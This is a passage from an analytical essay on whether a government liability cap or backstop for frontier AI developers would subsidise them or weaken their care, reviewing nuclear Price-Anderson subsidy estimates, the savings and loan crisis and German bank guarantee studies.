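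Detailed scenarios can improve estimates of the damage. The Treasury runs a yearly exercise for terrorism insurers, and in the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a cargo plane over data centers in Virginia and attack a large cloud provider at about the same time (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). At least 90% of the relevant insurers respond, and the whole terrorism insurance program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. A similar exercise for AI would be well worth that much. But the Treasury's exercise estimates what an attack would cost, and a premium also depends on how often to expect one.

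Trout and colleagues recognize that the modeling still has to be done, and they want risk-modeling firms and public authorities to estimate the level that AI losses would exceed only once in 100 or 250 years. Each estimate would give one point on the curve P(L > x), and a few points would show roughly what a cap is worth.

Nuclear insurers were reportedly rating the risk of nuclear incidents with remarkable accuracy by the 1970s, despite having very little data. They employed engineers and inspected the plants. AI insurers could do something similar, but a developer may replace its most capable model several times before the insurer has a year of claims data, whereas a reactor stays much the same for decades.

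## What the liability cap was worth to nuclear operators

Estimates of what the Price-Anderson liability cap saves a reactor's owner start at a few hundred thousand dollars a year. The best-known study estimated savings as high as $60 million a year, and others have gone higher. The estimates differ more than a hundredfold, partly because of a misread insurance contract. Yet economists had better information about reactors than anyone has about AI, including insurance premiums and engineers' estimates of how often the worst accidents should happen.

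### A curve through two points

Dubin and Rothwell (1990), in *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, made the best-known estimate. They had to judge the chance of losses larger than any American reactor had caused, and they had two clues. One was the premium for the first $160 million of coverage. The other was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's estimate of the chance of a worst-case loss. They connected the two with a log-logistic curve, in which the yearly chance that a reactor causes more than x dollars of damage is

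P(L > x) = 1 / (1 + e^a × x^b)

The numbers a and b set the curve's height and steepness. For large losses, the curve has nearly the same shape as the one in the previous section, with b as the tail exponent. A curve that fits both clues gives the expected damage above any cap.

Dubin and Rothwell estimate that the subsidy was worth $60 million per reactor per year from 1959 to 1982, when the cap was $560 million. Amendments in 1988 raised the cap to about $7 billion, which by their estimate reduced the subsidy to $22 million. Later conversions put that figure at $32 million to $33 million in 2001 dollars, which implies that the original is in dollars of the mid- to late 1980s.

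### What the insurers had agreed to pay

In a comment also titled *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998) argued that Dubin and Rothwell had misread the insurance and overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten.

Insurers covered the first $160 million of damage from any accident, however large. A $10 billion accident would cost them $160 million, so a low premium means they expect very few accidents of that size. Dubin and Rothwell had assumed that insurers paid only for accidents with total damage between $1 million and $160 million. Under that assumption, a $10 billion accident would cost insurers nothing, so they could charge a low premium even if disasters were frequent.

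Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), give the corrected equation:

(expected loss from accidents of $1 million to $160 million) + $160 million × P(L > $160 million) = $280,000

The right side is the yearly premium minus the insurer's costs and profit. The misreading left out the second term on the left. The other input was the regulator's estimate that a reactor has an 8 in 10 million chance each year of causing more than $10 billion of damage. With these inputs, Heyes and Liston-Heyes put the subsidy at $13.3 million before the amendments and $2.3 million after.

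A rough calculation shows that the old numbers couldn't be right. The second term can't be more than $280,000, so the chance of an accident above $160 million can't be more than 0.175% a year. The 1988 amendments made the industry responsible for damage between $560 million and $7 billion. At a 0.175% chance, covering that layer would cost at most $11.3 million a year, or about $16 million if 30% of the premium went to the insurer's costs and profit. But Dubin and Rothwell's estimate of the subsidy fell by $38 million when the cap rose, more than twice that amount.

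The corrected subsidy fell by $11 million, which is possible but still looks too large. A drop of that size implies that each reactor has at least a one-in-840 chance per year of causing more than $560 million of damage. In a fleet of about 100 reactors, such an accident would happen about every eight years, but the United States has never had one. Solving the two equations exactly, with the same log-logistic curve, gives a subsidy of only about $95,000 before the amendments and $50,000 after.

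The fitting method may explain the difference. Heyes and Liston-Heyes took the ratio of the two sides of each equation and chose a and b so that the two ratios multiplied to about one. They write that this keeps both ratios close to one, but ratios of 100 and 0.01 also multiply to one.

The exact answer isn't reliable either, because it depends heavily on the regulator's probability. Engineers could easily put the chance of a $10 billion accident at 5 in a million instead of 8 in 10 million. The tail exponent would then fall below 1, and the expected damage above the cap would be infinite unless someone assumed a maximum loss.

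Canadian law capped liability at C$75 million. Estimates of the yearly chance of the most severe accident at a reactor like those at Darlington, Ontario, ranged from less than one in a million to more than 11 in a million. Heyes and Liston-Heyes therefore ran ten scenarios, combining two accident probabilities with five levels of damage between C$1 billion and C$100 billion. They estimated that the cap provided a subsidy of between C$0.67 million and C$208 million per reactor per year, in 1995 Canadian dollars.

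The Canadian results also suggest a problem with the fit. Making a C$10 billion accident ten times as likely raised the subsidy only from C$14.7 million to C$16.3 million. If worst-case accidents were the main source of the subsidy, it should have risen much more.

### The estimates that others borrowed

In his 2002 article for the Cato Institute, Heyes disowned both American estimates as unreliable at best. The method assumes that insurers know the true odds of an accident and set premiums accordingly, but Heyes wrote that they are as ignorant of the odds as everyone else. He also quoted Rothwell's own view that it was time to reexamine the approach.

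Premiums have changed little relative to coverage. The $280,000 in the corrected equation corresponds to a premium of about $400,000, or 0.25 cents per dollar of coverage. The average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. For $500 million of coverage, that is 0.22 cents per dollar. The risk may have stayed about the same, or insurers may have had little reason to revise the rate.

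Heyes himself guessed that the subsidy could be anywhere from 0.5 to 30 cents per kilowatt-hour. The upper figure may be a misprint. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so 30 cents would come to $2.4 billion per reactor and more than $240 billion for the 103 reactors then covered. A subsidy that large would imply more than two $100 billion accidents every year. The article also says that Heyes and Liston-Heyes's analysis suggests 2 to 3 cents, but their $2.3 million works out to 0.03 cents. Heyes may have been thinking of the most pessimistic Canadian scenarios.

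By then the original estimate had spread widely. In the mid-1990s, the economist Ralph Winter cited the $22 million in the Canadian court case and said it was roughly half the capital cost of a reactor. According to *Is the Price-Anderson Act a Subsidy?*, a campaign fact sheet from the Safe Energy Communication Council, the federal Energy Information Administration put the subsidy to the whole industry at $3.05 billion a year in 1991 dollars.

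According to the fact sheet, the agency relied on Dubin and Rothwell for that total, so it does not independently confirm their estimate. Divided among the roughly 110 reactors of the time, the total comes to about $28 million each, close to their $22 million once that figure is adjusted for inflation. If the total were reduced in the same proportion as the post-1988 estimate, it would be about $320 million.

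The fact sheet also reports a much lower official estimate, which the General Accounting Office made in 1975. Starting from the premiums of the time, the office estimated that without the cap, insurance would cost between $317,000 and $403,000 more per reactor per year in 2001 dollars, with the lower figure for sites with more than one reactor. The calculation assumed that insurers would refund two-thirds of the premiums after ten years without an accident. That refund makes sense for ordinary insurance, but ten years without an accident provide very little evidence about the risk of one that might happen once in a million years.

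### Starting from the accident instead

The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) used a different method and estimated the subsidy at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2006 dollars. It started with a regulator's study of the Surry plant in Virginia, which found that fires would cause an accident with more than 1,000 deaths at most once in a million years. It based injuries and property damage on a simulated release at the Limerick plant near Philadelphia, and valued each death at $5 million and each injury at $2.5 million.

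The budget office's $600,000 estimate doesn't match the accident it describes. An accident that causes $500 billion in damage and happens three times in 100 million years would cost an average of $15,000 a year. To reach $600,000, the accident would have to be 40 times as likely, or a little more than once in a million years. That would be closer to the probabilities in the Surry study, so the mistake may be in the stated frequency. The budget office cautions that the estimate isn't precise, and says that even $6 million a year would raise the cost of nuclear power by only 1%.

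In *Nuclear Power* (2011), written for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Koplow criticizes the budget office for giving too little detail for readers to check its assumptions. He also discusses a French estimate by Fiore of no more than 3.3 million euros per reactor per year, which may leave out deliberate attacks and accidents involving stored fuel. Koplow adopts a range of 0.1 to 2.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The upper end comes from Heyes's article, which he cites as giving 0.5 to 2.5 cents, so it is no better supported than Heyes's guess.

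| Estimate | Yearly subsidy per reactor | Dollars of | Cents per kilowatt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Accounting Office, 1975 | $317,000 to $403,000 | 2001 | 0.004 to 0.005 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, $560 million cap | $60 million | 1980s | 0.76 |
| Dubin and Rothwell, $7 billion cap | $22 million | 1980s | 0.28 |
| Energy Information Administration, 1992 | about $28 million | 1991 | 0.35 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, $560 million cap | $13.3 million | 1980s | 0.17 |
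| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, $7 billion cap | $2.3 million | 1980s | 0.03 |
| Heyes and Liston-Heyes, Canada | C$0.67 million to C$208 million | 1995 | 0.01 to 3.58 (Canadian) |
| Congressional Budget Office, 2008 | $600,000 | 2006 | 0.008 |
| Koplow, 2011 | $8 million to $197 million | mixed | 0.1 to 2.5 |

The American conversions between dollars per reactor and cents per kilowatt-hour assume the 1,000-megawatt reactor described above.

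A month after Koplow's report, an earthquake and tsunami caused the Fukushima disaster in Japan. *Nuclear insurance subsidies cost from post-Fukushima accounting based on media sources* (Laureto and Pearce, 2016) collects press estimates of the damage, which range from $20 billion to $525 billion. It divides these by the electricity the plant produced in its lifetime to get an insurance cost of 22 cents to $5.78 per kilowatt-hour.

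Both figures imply that the plant produced about 91 billion kilowatt-hours over its lifetime. Its six reactors, with a combined capacity of roughly 4.7 gigawatts, could have produced that much in a little over two years, but the oldest had been running for four decades. The study therefore seems to overstate the cost per kilowatt-hour several times over. It also assigns the whole cost of the disaster to the one plant that had it, whereas an insurer would spread the cost across all the plants that might have had one.

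The worldwide record allows a cruder estimate. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years of operation, two accidents, Chernobyl and Fukushima, each did more than $10 billion of damage. That is a rate of about one per 10,000 reactor-years, more than 100 times what the American regulator had assumed. If an American reactor had the same chance of a $100 billion accident, the expected damage above today's cap of about $16 billion would be $8.4 million a year, or 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour. American reactors are probably safer than Chernobyl's was, and two accidents are a small sample, but this seems a more reasonable guess than either end of the published range.

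### If it was worth so little, why fight for it?

A subsidy of $2.3 million would be about a third of 1% of a reactor's revenue at the average electricity price Atomic Insights gives for 2006. Koplow asks why the industry would spend half a century defending something so small. He suspects that much of the cap's value comes from cheaper financing. He quotes the credit-rating agency Fitch, which called the 2005 renewal vital to new nuclear investment. In Canada, a vice president of New Brunswick Power said in 1994 that the utility wouldn't have built its Point Lepreau plant without the cap, according to Heyes and Liston-Heyes.

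People in the industry have reason to exaggerate how much they need the cap, but Koplow's explanation is plausible. Heyes and Liston-Heyes assume that owners could buy unlimited coverage at the expected loss plus the usual 30% for the insurer. If investors charged five to seven times the expected loss, as the AI Frontiers proposal for catastrophe bonds assumed, the $2.3 million would become $8 million to $11 million. And if nobody would sell the coverage at any price, a company might build a reactor only if it had the cap, even if the expected damage above the cap was tiny.

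The cap may therefore have led to more reactors even if the average subsidy was not large. Whether it led to too many depends partly on what the reactors replaced. Heyes and Liston-Heyes cite a 1992 estimate that Ontario's coal plants, even with scrubbers, caused 3.5 cents of uncompensated harm per kilowatt-hour. The nuclear subsidy was less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour in most of their scenarios.

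### What an owner loses by being careless

None of these estimates measure whether owners took less care because of the cap. A larger subsidy doesn't necessarily mean less care, because the cap limits what the whole industry pays, while an owner's care depends on what it would pay itself if its reactor were damaged.

By Koplow's figures, the industry would have provided up to $12.7 billion after an accident in 2010, but the owner of the damaged reactor would have paid at most $117.5 million beyond what its insurer covered. The owner would have owed the same amount whether the accident did $13 billion or $500 billion of damage.

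Suppose an owner could cut the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from one in 10,000 to one in 20,000. Under full liability, this would save the owner $5 million a year in expected damages. If the owner owed only the $117.5 million, it would save about $6,000 a year.

An operator has a stronger financial reason to protect its own plant than to avoid liability to the public. Koplow reports that Constellation Energy carried more than $6 billion of insurance against damage to its nuclear property and lost business. If the accident cost an uninsured operator $6 billion in such losses, the same precaution would save it $300,000 a year. That is 50 times what the precaution saves it in liability to the public, but only 6% of what it would save under full liability. An insured operator would save even less unless its insurers rewarded the precaution.

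The 1988 amendments therefore greatly increased the compensation available to the public but added little to what a careless owner would pay, because most of the additional money would come from other companies. By Heyes and Liston-Heyes's figures, the subsidy fell by more than four-fifths, but owners' incentives to be careful improved much less.

This also makes the amendments a poor test of whether liability affects care. A researcher could compare unplanned shutdowns, inspection results or safety spending before and after 1988, but the amendments added so little liability that even owners who responded strongly to it would have changed little. Accidents are too rare to compare. According to Heyes and Liston-Heyes, a 1989 article by Dubin and Rothwell on the adoption of reactor safety systems examined how badly the cap weakens safety incentives. But Heyes still saw almost no hard evidence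 in 2002.

A case in Ontario shows how hard such evidence is to interpret. In 1997 the utility Ontario Hydro shut down seven of its 19 reactors after a report criticized its management and called safety only "minimally acceptable." Critics of liability caps would expect poor safety at a utility with a very low cap, as Ontario Hydro had. But it was also a monopoly, and its managers might have been just as careless with unlimited liability.

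### From reactors to AI models

Frontier AI resembles nuclear power in having few firms, rare disasters and private insurance that covers only the first small part of a much larger possible loss. Dubin and Rothwell priced the nuclear cap by extending a curve from what insurers charge, and someone could try to price an AI cap the same way. For reactors, the curve had to stretch from $160 million to $10 billion, a factor of about 60. For AI, it would have to stretch from Munich Re's $50 million policies to a $100 billion disaster, a factor of 2,000. Another problem is that those policies cover errors by a model, so their price may be almost no help in estimating the chance that someone uses a model to design a pathogen.

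The second clue, an engineering estimate of accident risk, is missing for frontier models. Nuclear engineers can trace how pumps, valves and operators might fail in sequence and use experience to estimate the chance of each failure, yet their estimates for a single type of reactor still differed more than tenfold. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for a frontier model, and some of the disasters people fear involve an attacker who would look for whatever the engineers had missed. Regulators also license reactors, which may keep operators careful despite the cap, so a study showing that the nuclear cap had little effect on care would be weak evidence that an AI cap would be harmless.

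A shared pool could work better for AI than for nuclear power because there are few AI developers. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts 95 reactors in the nuclear industry's pool, each owing up to $158 million, so the owner of one damaged reactor contributes about 1% of the pool. In the five-developer pool described earlier, the developer responsible for a disaster would contribute a fifth. After a $100 billion disaster, it would lose $5.1 billion in all, more than 30 times what the reactor's owner would owe the nuclear pool.

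## What government guarantees did to banks' funding costs and risk-taking

Reactor accidents are too rare to show whether the Price-Anderson cap made owners careless. Economists have far more evidence on bank guarantees, because banks fail much more often and the United States has insured deposits since the 1930s. They can compare banks that have a guarantee with banks that don't, including what lenders charge each. Fairly strong evidence shows that guarantees make borrowing cheaper, but it is harder to tell whether they also lead banks to take more risk. Studies of a single German reform have reached opposite conclusions.

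### The savings and loan crisis

American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money as long-term mortgages. The Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC) promised to repay depositors if a thrift failed. It charged thrifts a flat premium per dollar of deposits, however risky their loans were.

When interest rates rose in the late 1970s, thrifts had to pay more to keep their depositors, but their old mortgages earned no more than before. Suppose a thrift had $100 million in new 30-year mortgages at 6% and $95 million in deposits. If it had to pay 9% on the deposits, it would lose about $2.6 million a year and use up its $5 million in capital within two years. It would already be insolvent, because with market rates at 9%, a buyer would pay only about $75 million for the mortgages, $20 million less than the thrift owed its depositors. But its books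 would still show the mortgages at their full value.

Federal and state governments responded by letting thrifts make riskier kinds of loans, hold less capital, and use accounting methods that made their capital look larger. In 1980 Congress raised the deposit insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000. A weak thrift could then attract large deposits by offering high interest, and depositors within the limit had little reason to check whether it was sound. For some years, supervisors had fewer resources for examining thrifts even as the loans became riskier.

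By the end of 1986, 441 thrifts with $113 billion in assets were insolvent even on their own books. The FSLIC was insolvent too, so it couldn't afford to close them all and pay their depositors. By the end of 1988 its deficit had reached $75 billion, according to a General Accounting Office figure in *Closing troubled financial institutions* (1990).

### A bet with the insurer's money

Suppose a thrift's assets are worth exactly what it owes, so its owners have no equity left to lose. It can make an investment that has a 40% chance of gaining $10 million and a 60% chance of losing $10 million. On average, the investment loses $2 million. But the owners keep the gain and bear none of the loss, so they expect to make $4 million. The insurer covers the loss, so it expects to pay $6 million.

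| Owners' money in the thrift | Owners' expected result | Insurer's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | $4 million gain | $6 million |
| $5 million | $1 million gain | $3 million |
| $10 million | $2 million loss | None |

Owners with more than about $6.7 million at stake would turn the investment down. This is why regulators require banks to hold capital, and why letting thrifts hold less was dangerous.

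If the thrift makes the investment and loses, the insurer can close it and pay $10 million. If supervisors leave it open, the owners need a bigger bet to profit, because winning another $10 million bet would only recover the first loss. A bet that wins or loses $20 million at the same odds again gives them an expected $4 million. If they lose both bets, the insurer owes $30 million.

Before the first bet, the insurer's expected loss is $6 million if supervisors close the thrift after one failure and $10.8 million if they allow the second bet. If they had closed the thrift as soon as its net worth reached zero, the insurer would have lost nothing.

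*On the valuation of deposit institutions*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, describes an underpriced guarantee as capital that the government contributes to a bank. In its example, investors might pay up to $4 million for shares in a thrift with no net worth, and all of that value would come from the insurer.

Between 1986 and 1995, the government closed or otherwise resolved 1,043 thrifts with $519 billion in assets. The direct cost to taxpayers was $124 billion, according to Econlib, and healthy thrifts and commercial banks paid about $30 billion more. From 1986 to 1989, the FSLIC collected less than $6 billion in premiums.

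The government also had trouble estimating what it owed. In early 1989, most forecasts of the cost of the remaining closures were between $30 billion and $50 billion. By June 1991, the official range was $100 billion to $160 billion. The closures eventually cost about $83 billion. Officials had the thrifts' accounts and could inspect their loans, yet their forecasts were first far too low and then far too high.

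Not all of the final cost came from moral hazard, however. Interest rates had already put many thrifts in trouble before they started making riskier loans. Others failed when regional economies and property markets collapsed, or after Congress withdrew tax benefits for commercial real estate in 1986. Careful owners would have lost money too, though probably less.

### Why the insurance seemed safe for so long

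Flat-premium deposit insurance worked well for most of its first 50 years. In *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, Keeley (1990) tried to explain why it stopped working in the 1980s. His explanation depends on a bank's franchise value, also called charter value, which is what its expected future profits are worth today. Owners lose those profits if the bank fails, so a high franchise value discourages gambling even when insurance covers the depositors.

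Suppose the thrift with no net worth has loyal customers who will bring it future profits worth $8 million today, which is its franchise value. If the owners make the $10 million bet, they have a 40% chance of gaining $10 million and a 60% chance of losing the $8 million franchise. They expect to lose $0.8 million, so they refuse. If new competitors reduce the franchise value to $3 million while the insurance and the premium stay the same, the bet offers an expected gain of $2.2 million and the owners accept it.

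Keeley hypothesized that growing competition had reduced banks' franchise values, and that banks responded by holding riskier assets and less capital. The working-paper version of *Deposit insurance, risk, and market power in banking* describes a sample of 85 large banking firms from 1970 to 1986. Keeley found that risk rose as franchise values fell. But interest rates and regulation were also changing in those years, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of competition. Other tests of the link between franchise value and risk have had mixed results.

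Some people blame supervisors more than the insurance. Premiums had been flat for decades, so they can't alone explain a collapse in the 1980s. By then, thrifts had gained more freedom to take risks, and supervisors were doing less to stop them. In the example, prompt closure would have prevented both bets, whatever the premium. The economist Edward Kane gave the most weight to the combination of fixed-rate insurance and late closures.

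Kane blames both deposit insurance and poor supervision, which is more convincing than blaming either alone. Uninsured depositors would have fled the insolvent thrifts and forced them to close. Insurance let the thrifts stay open and attract new deposits, so only supervisors could stop them, and the government failed to supervise them well.

Keeley's explanation also makes a long record without losses less reassuring, because a guarantee may do little harm while the firms it covers are profitable and much more after competition has reduced their profits. This weakens the case for an AI backstop based on Price-Anderson's clean record, since many reactor owners were monopolies with secure customers.

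### Comparing countries

*Does deposit insurance increase banking system stability?* (Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache, 2002) compared 61 countries between 1980 and 1997 and found that explicit deposit insurance tended to make banking crises more likely, especially where interest rates were deregulated and institutions were weak. The effect tended to be stronger when the insurance covered more, when a fund backed it, and when the government ran it instead of the private sector.

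The finding on institutions fits what happened to the thrifts, since good supervisors can stop banks from exploiting a guarantee. Trout's AI indemnity program would be run by the government and collect fees in advance, and both features were associated with worse outcomes among banks. A fund may make the guarantee more credible and so lead depositors to monitor their banks even less. But a fund can also collect risk-based premiums, which would discourage risk-taking if they could be set accurately.

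These comparisons have a selection problem, because countries with fragile banks may be more likely to adopt insurance. That could make insurance look dangerous even if it had no effect. Suppose half of all countries have weak banks and a 30% chance of a crisis, the other half have strong banks and a 10% chance, and insurance changes neither figure. If three-quarters of the weak group but only a quarter of the strong group adopt insurance, crises will occur in 25% of insured countries and 15% of uninsured ones.

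The economist Klueh found signs of such a bias. After correcting for it, he concluded that explicit insurance had only a moderate effect on the chance of a crisis, and that any effect was stabilizing.

These studies also don't show what would happen if banks and depositors expected no help. Governments without formal deposit insurance often rescue depositors anyway, so the studies partly compare explicit guarantees with implicit ones.

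### When German banks lost their guarantees

Germany provides a cleaner test because it removed a guarantee when its banks weren't in a crisis. State and local governments had long guaranteed the public savings banks and Landesbanken. The savings banks were mostly small lenders to households and local businesses. The Landesbanken were large regional banks that lent to bigger companies and raised much of their money by selling bonds. Private competitors complained that the guarantees were an unfair subsidy, and in July 2001 the European Union and Germany agreed to end them.

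*The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking* (Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler, 2012) compared the savings banks' business customers before and after the decision, using accounts for 87,702 borrowers from 1996 to 2006. It measured each borrower's safety with a Z-score, which is higher for safer borrowers and is a weighted sum of financial ratios such as profits to assets and net worth to liabilities.

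After the decision, the average borrower's score rose by 7.7%, and the average loan shrank by 17.5%. Savings banks dropped existing borrowers with higher credit risk and set tighter standards for new ones. The remaining borrowers paid interest rates 0.88 percentage points higher, even though they were safer. On average, a business that had borrowed €1 million would have had a loan of €825,000 and paid about €7,300 a year more in interest on it than at the old rate. The interest rate figure is less certain than the others because an earlier draft of *The impact of public guarantees on bank risk taking* put the increase at 0.46 percentage points.

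The change was larger at savings banks that had gained more from the guarantee. In the version published in 2014, Gropp and colleagues reported no such effects among 877 other German banks that had never had the guarantee. They also found that yields rose on savings banks' bonds but not on other banks' bonds when the decision was announced, so the guarantee had evidently made borrowing cheaper.

The detailed records cover only the savings banks' customers, so the comparison with other banks relies on banks' broader financial accounts. Still, the results are what critics of guarantees would predict.

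The Landesbanken, by contrast, lent to riskier companies after the decision. *Government Guarantees and Bank Risk Taking Incentives* (Fischer, Hainz and colleagues, 2014) examined 1,578 loans to German companies between 1997 and 2008, most of them made by groups of banks. It used a different Z-score and compared each borrower with the average German company. The Landesbanken's borrowers scored 0.10 below average before the decision and 0.63 below afterward, while other banks' borrowers scored 0.24 below in both periods. Other banks raised their interest margins, but the Landesbanken kept theirs about the same despite the added risk.

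Fischer and colleagues attribute this to a fall in franchise value, the value of a bank's future profits. The Landesbanken knew that borrowing would become more expensive, which lowered their franchise value and gave them less to lose. The banks whose credit ratings were going to fall most also shifted their lending toward the riskiest borrowers.

But Landesbanken could keep selling guaranteed bonds until July 2005, as long as the bonds came due by the end of 2015, so their creditors had no reason to worry yet. They sold a lot of these bonds and also moved into short-term debt backed by mortgages and other assets, a market that later collapsed in the financial crisis. Seven Landesbanken sponsored an average of 7% of the world market for this debt, and 8.4% in 2006.

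The four-year transition can't fully explain why these results differ, because the savings banks had the same transition and seem to have become more careful. However, Körner and Schnabel (2013), in *Abolishing Public Guarantees in the Absence of Market Discipline*, found that the savings banks took more risk after losing the guarantee. They argue that the Landesbanken passed on their higher borrowing costs through the public banking network, which reduced the savings banks' franchise values too.

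| Study | Banks that lost the guarantee | Borrowing costs | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gropp and colleagues | Savings banks | Rose | Fell |
| Körner and Schnabel | Savings banks | Rose | Rose |
| Fischer and colleagues | Landesbanken | Rose | Rose |

All three studies agree about borrowing costs, but their findings on risk differ because a guarantee has two opposing effects. It gives creditors less reason to monitor the bank, but it also makes the bank more profitable and gives its owners more to lose. The German evidence suggests that either effect can be large enough to matter, but we can't infer from it which would be larger in another industry.

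### Banks that expect a rescue

German banks also provide evidence about rescues that nobody has promised. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, asked whether banks with a better chance of rescue were more likely to get into trouble. A simple comparison would be misleading, since only troubled banks need a rescue. They therefore estimated two equations, roughly

chance of rescue if in distress = Φ(bank's characteristics + regional politics and other local factors)

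chance of distress = Φ(γ × expected chance of rescue + bank's characteristics)

where Φ, as in Merton's formula, turns a number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient γ measures how strongly banks respond to the prospect of rescue. The method works only if the local factors in the first equation influence rescues without directly influencing risk.

Raising a bank's expected chance of rescue from one standard deviation below average to one above increased its yearly chance of distress from 6.6% to 9.4%. That would be about three more distressed banks a year for every 100.

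The draft version of the study shows why the effect could be large. About 8% of banks were in distress each year. New capital went to 6.1% of all banks and only 1.9% disappeared in mergers, so roughly three-quarters of troubled banks were rescued. If a bank took enough extra risk to raise its chance of distress by one percentage point, its chance of disappearing and losing its valuable franchise would rise by only about a quarter of a point.

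Fischer and colleagues cite research showing that government-owned banks lend more in election years, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption about politics. If regional politics also affects how banks lend, Dam and Koetter may have mistaken some of that effect for a response to expected rescues.

The rescue money came from insurance funds run by the banks' own associations, not from taxpayers. These funds are much like the mutual that Dattani proposes for AI developers. If Dam and Koetter are right, the members didn't police each other well enough to eliminate moral hazard.

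*Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard* (Dam and Koetter, 2011 draft) also tested whether supervisors could reduce moral hazard. Warnings didn't reduce it, and restrictions on a bank's business seemed not to either, although such measures may have reduced risk in general. Actions aimed directly at managers, such as dismissing them, did reduce moral hazard, and penalties did so to a lesser extent. This is the most practical finding for anyone designing a backstop, because it suggests that managers need something of their own at stake.

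### Banks that are too big to fail

Some banks are so large that investors expect a government to rescue them. Economists estimate the value of that expectation by comparing what a large bank pays to borrow with what an equally risky small bank pays. Suppose a bank has $800 billion in uninsured debt and pays 0.3 percentage points less than a small bank with the same risk. The expected rescue then saves it $2.4 billion a year.

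Two banks with the same risk are hard to find. Large banks may be safer because they lend to more kinds of borrowers, and investors may accept lower interest because their bonds are easier to resell. If these advantages account for 0.1 points of the difference, the estimated subsidy falls to $1.6 billion. The estimate also depends on when economists make it, because an expected rescue, like any put option, is worth much more when trouble is likely. A figure from a financial crisis therefore can't be applied to a calm year.

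Another method compares a bank's credit rating with the rating it would have without government support. The Landesbanken are an unusually good example because their support ended. Fischer and colleagues report that ratings on their ordinary bonds fell by two to six notches (steps on an agency's rating scale) in 2005. The banks' stand-alone ratings, which ignore outside support, hadn't changed significantly since 2001, so the whole downgrade seems to come from losing the guarantee. Some investors probably expected help even afterward, since state governments still owned the banks.

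Prices can also show whether creditors are paying attention to risk. When a firm gets into trouble, its shares and debt normally both lose value, and the debt follows the shares more closely as the firm becomes riskier. If creditors expect a rescue, the debt stays steady while the shares fall. Hett and Schmidt found that in the 2008 crisis, the link between a firm's risk and how closely its debt followed its shares weakened after the investment bank Bear Stearns was rescued and almost vanished after Lehman Brothers failed.

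Creditors worried less about risk after the government let Lehman fail. Many governments then nationalized banks or guaranteed their debts, so investors may have concluded that nobody would allow a second Lehman. The effect was stronger for investment banks and large financial institutions, and Hett and Schmidt found nothing comparable for companies outside finance. AI developers may therefore lack this advantage today, unless investors come to see them as equally indispensable.

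Evidence that a bank borrows more cheaply doesn't prove that it uses the savings to take more risk. It might keep them as profit, which would raise its franchise value and give it a reason to be cautious. Estimates of the too-big-to-fail subsidy are therefore evidence only about whether a backstop would subsidize AI developers, not about whether it would make them reckless.

### What carries over to AI developers

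Banks run mostly on borrowed money, while AI developers rely more on money from shareholders. If a bank's capital is 5% of its assets, a fairly ordinary loss can wipe out its owners. The developer with $400 billion and no debts would bear the full cost of a $10 billion accident, even with a $20 billion liability cap. It resembles the thrift in the first row of the earlier table only for losses above the cap. For smaller losses, it resembles the thrift in the last row, whose owners had enough at stake to refuse a bad bet.

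A liability backstop also wouldn't keep a failing developer in business. An insolvent thrift could keep growing because insured depositors would still lend to it. A developer whose shares were worthless would still have to find money for salaries and computing power, even if the government had promised to pay its future victims. Its lenders might charge slightly less, but they could still lose money if the business failed for reasons other than liability. The growth of insolvent thrifts, the most expensive part of the thrift crisis, therefore has no clear counterpart here unless the government also guaranteed loans for data centers.

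The evidence on creditors also applies poorly to AI. Uninsured depositors can put pressure on a reckless bank by withdrawing their money, but the people an AI disaster might hurt have no similar way to pressure a developer, so promising to compensate them removes little outside pressure. If a backstop makes developers less careful, it will do so mainly by reducing what their owners can lose.

Those owners have a lot of franchise value at stake, which is the strongest reason to think developers would behave better than the thrifts did. If a disaster would cost the developer $40 billion of its own business, the $300 million precaution would be worth buying even with the $20 billion cap (see the section on the critics). But that incentive comes from profits the developer already expects, and a backstop would add little to it.

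In that example, the cap saves the developer $600 million a year and adds about $6 billion to its market value. If a disaster destroyed all of that added value, the precaution would be worth another $30 million a year to the developer. But the cap also removes $400 million of the precaution's yearly value by reducing what the developer would owe. The effect that may have made guaranteed German banks more cautious is therefore far too small to offset the moral hazard here. That effect could be larger for a bank because a guarantee lowers the interest on most of its funding.

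Franchise value can also disappear quickly. Suppose a rival releases a much better model, and the value of the developer's business falls from $400 billion to $10 billion. Its owners can now lose at most $10 billion, so the precaution saves them only $50 million a year, with or without the cap. They might also see a hurried release as their best chance of recovering, as thrift owners saw risky loans. Keeley's research suggests watching developers that have fallen behind at least as closely as the leaders. A backstop could require developers that have fallen behind to keep a minimum amount of capital or lose coverage for new models.

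Ending a backstop could be dangerous too. If Congress gave developers four years' notice, they would have a reason to rush their riskiest projects while the government still covered them, as the Landesbanken did with their guaranteed bonds. Fischer and colleagues advise governments against long transitions. For AI, Congress could keep covering systems already in use but exclude any model released after the announcement. Developers would still lose some franchise value at once, but the old guarantee wouldn't cover risks from new models.

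## Whether firms take more care when they are liable for more

The argument over a backstop assumes that developers' safety decisions depend on how much they might have to pay. If they don't, neither a cap nor full liability would change how careful developers are. Studies of bank guarantees disagree about their effect on risk-taking. Economists have tested the effect of liability more directly in other hazardous industries, usually after a law or court ruling suddenly changed what some companies owed. Most of those companies changed their behavior in response. However, the harm in these studies was mostly routine, and the evidence on AI developers is much weaker.

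### Parent companies and their subsidiaries' pollution

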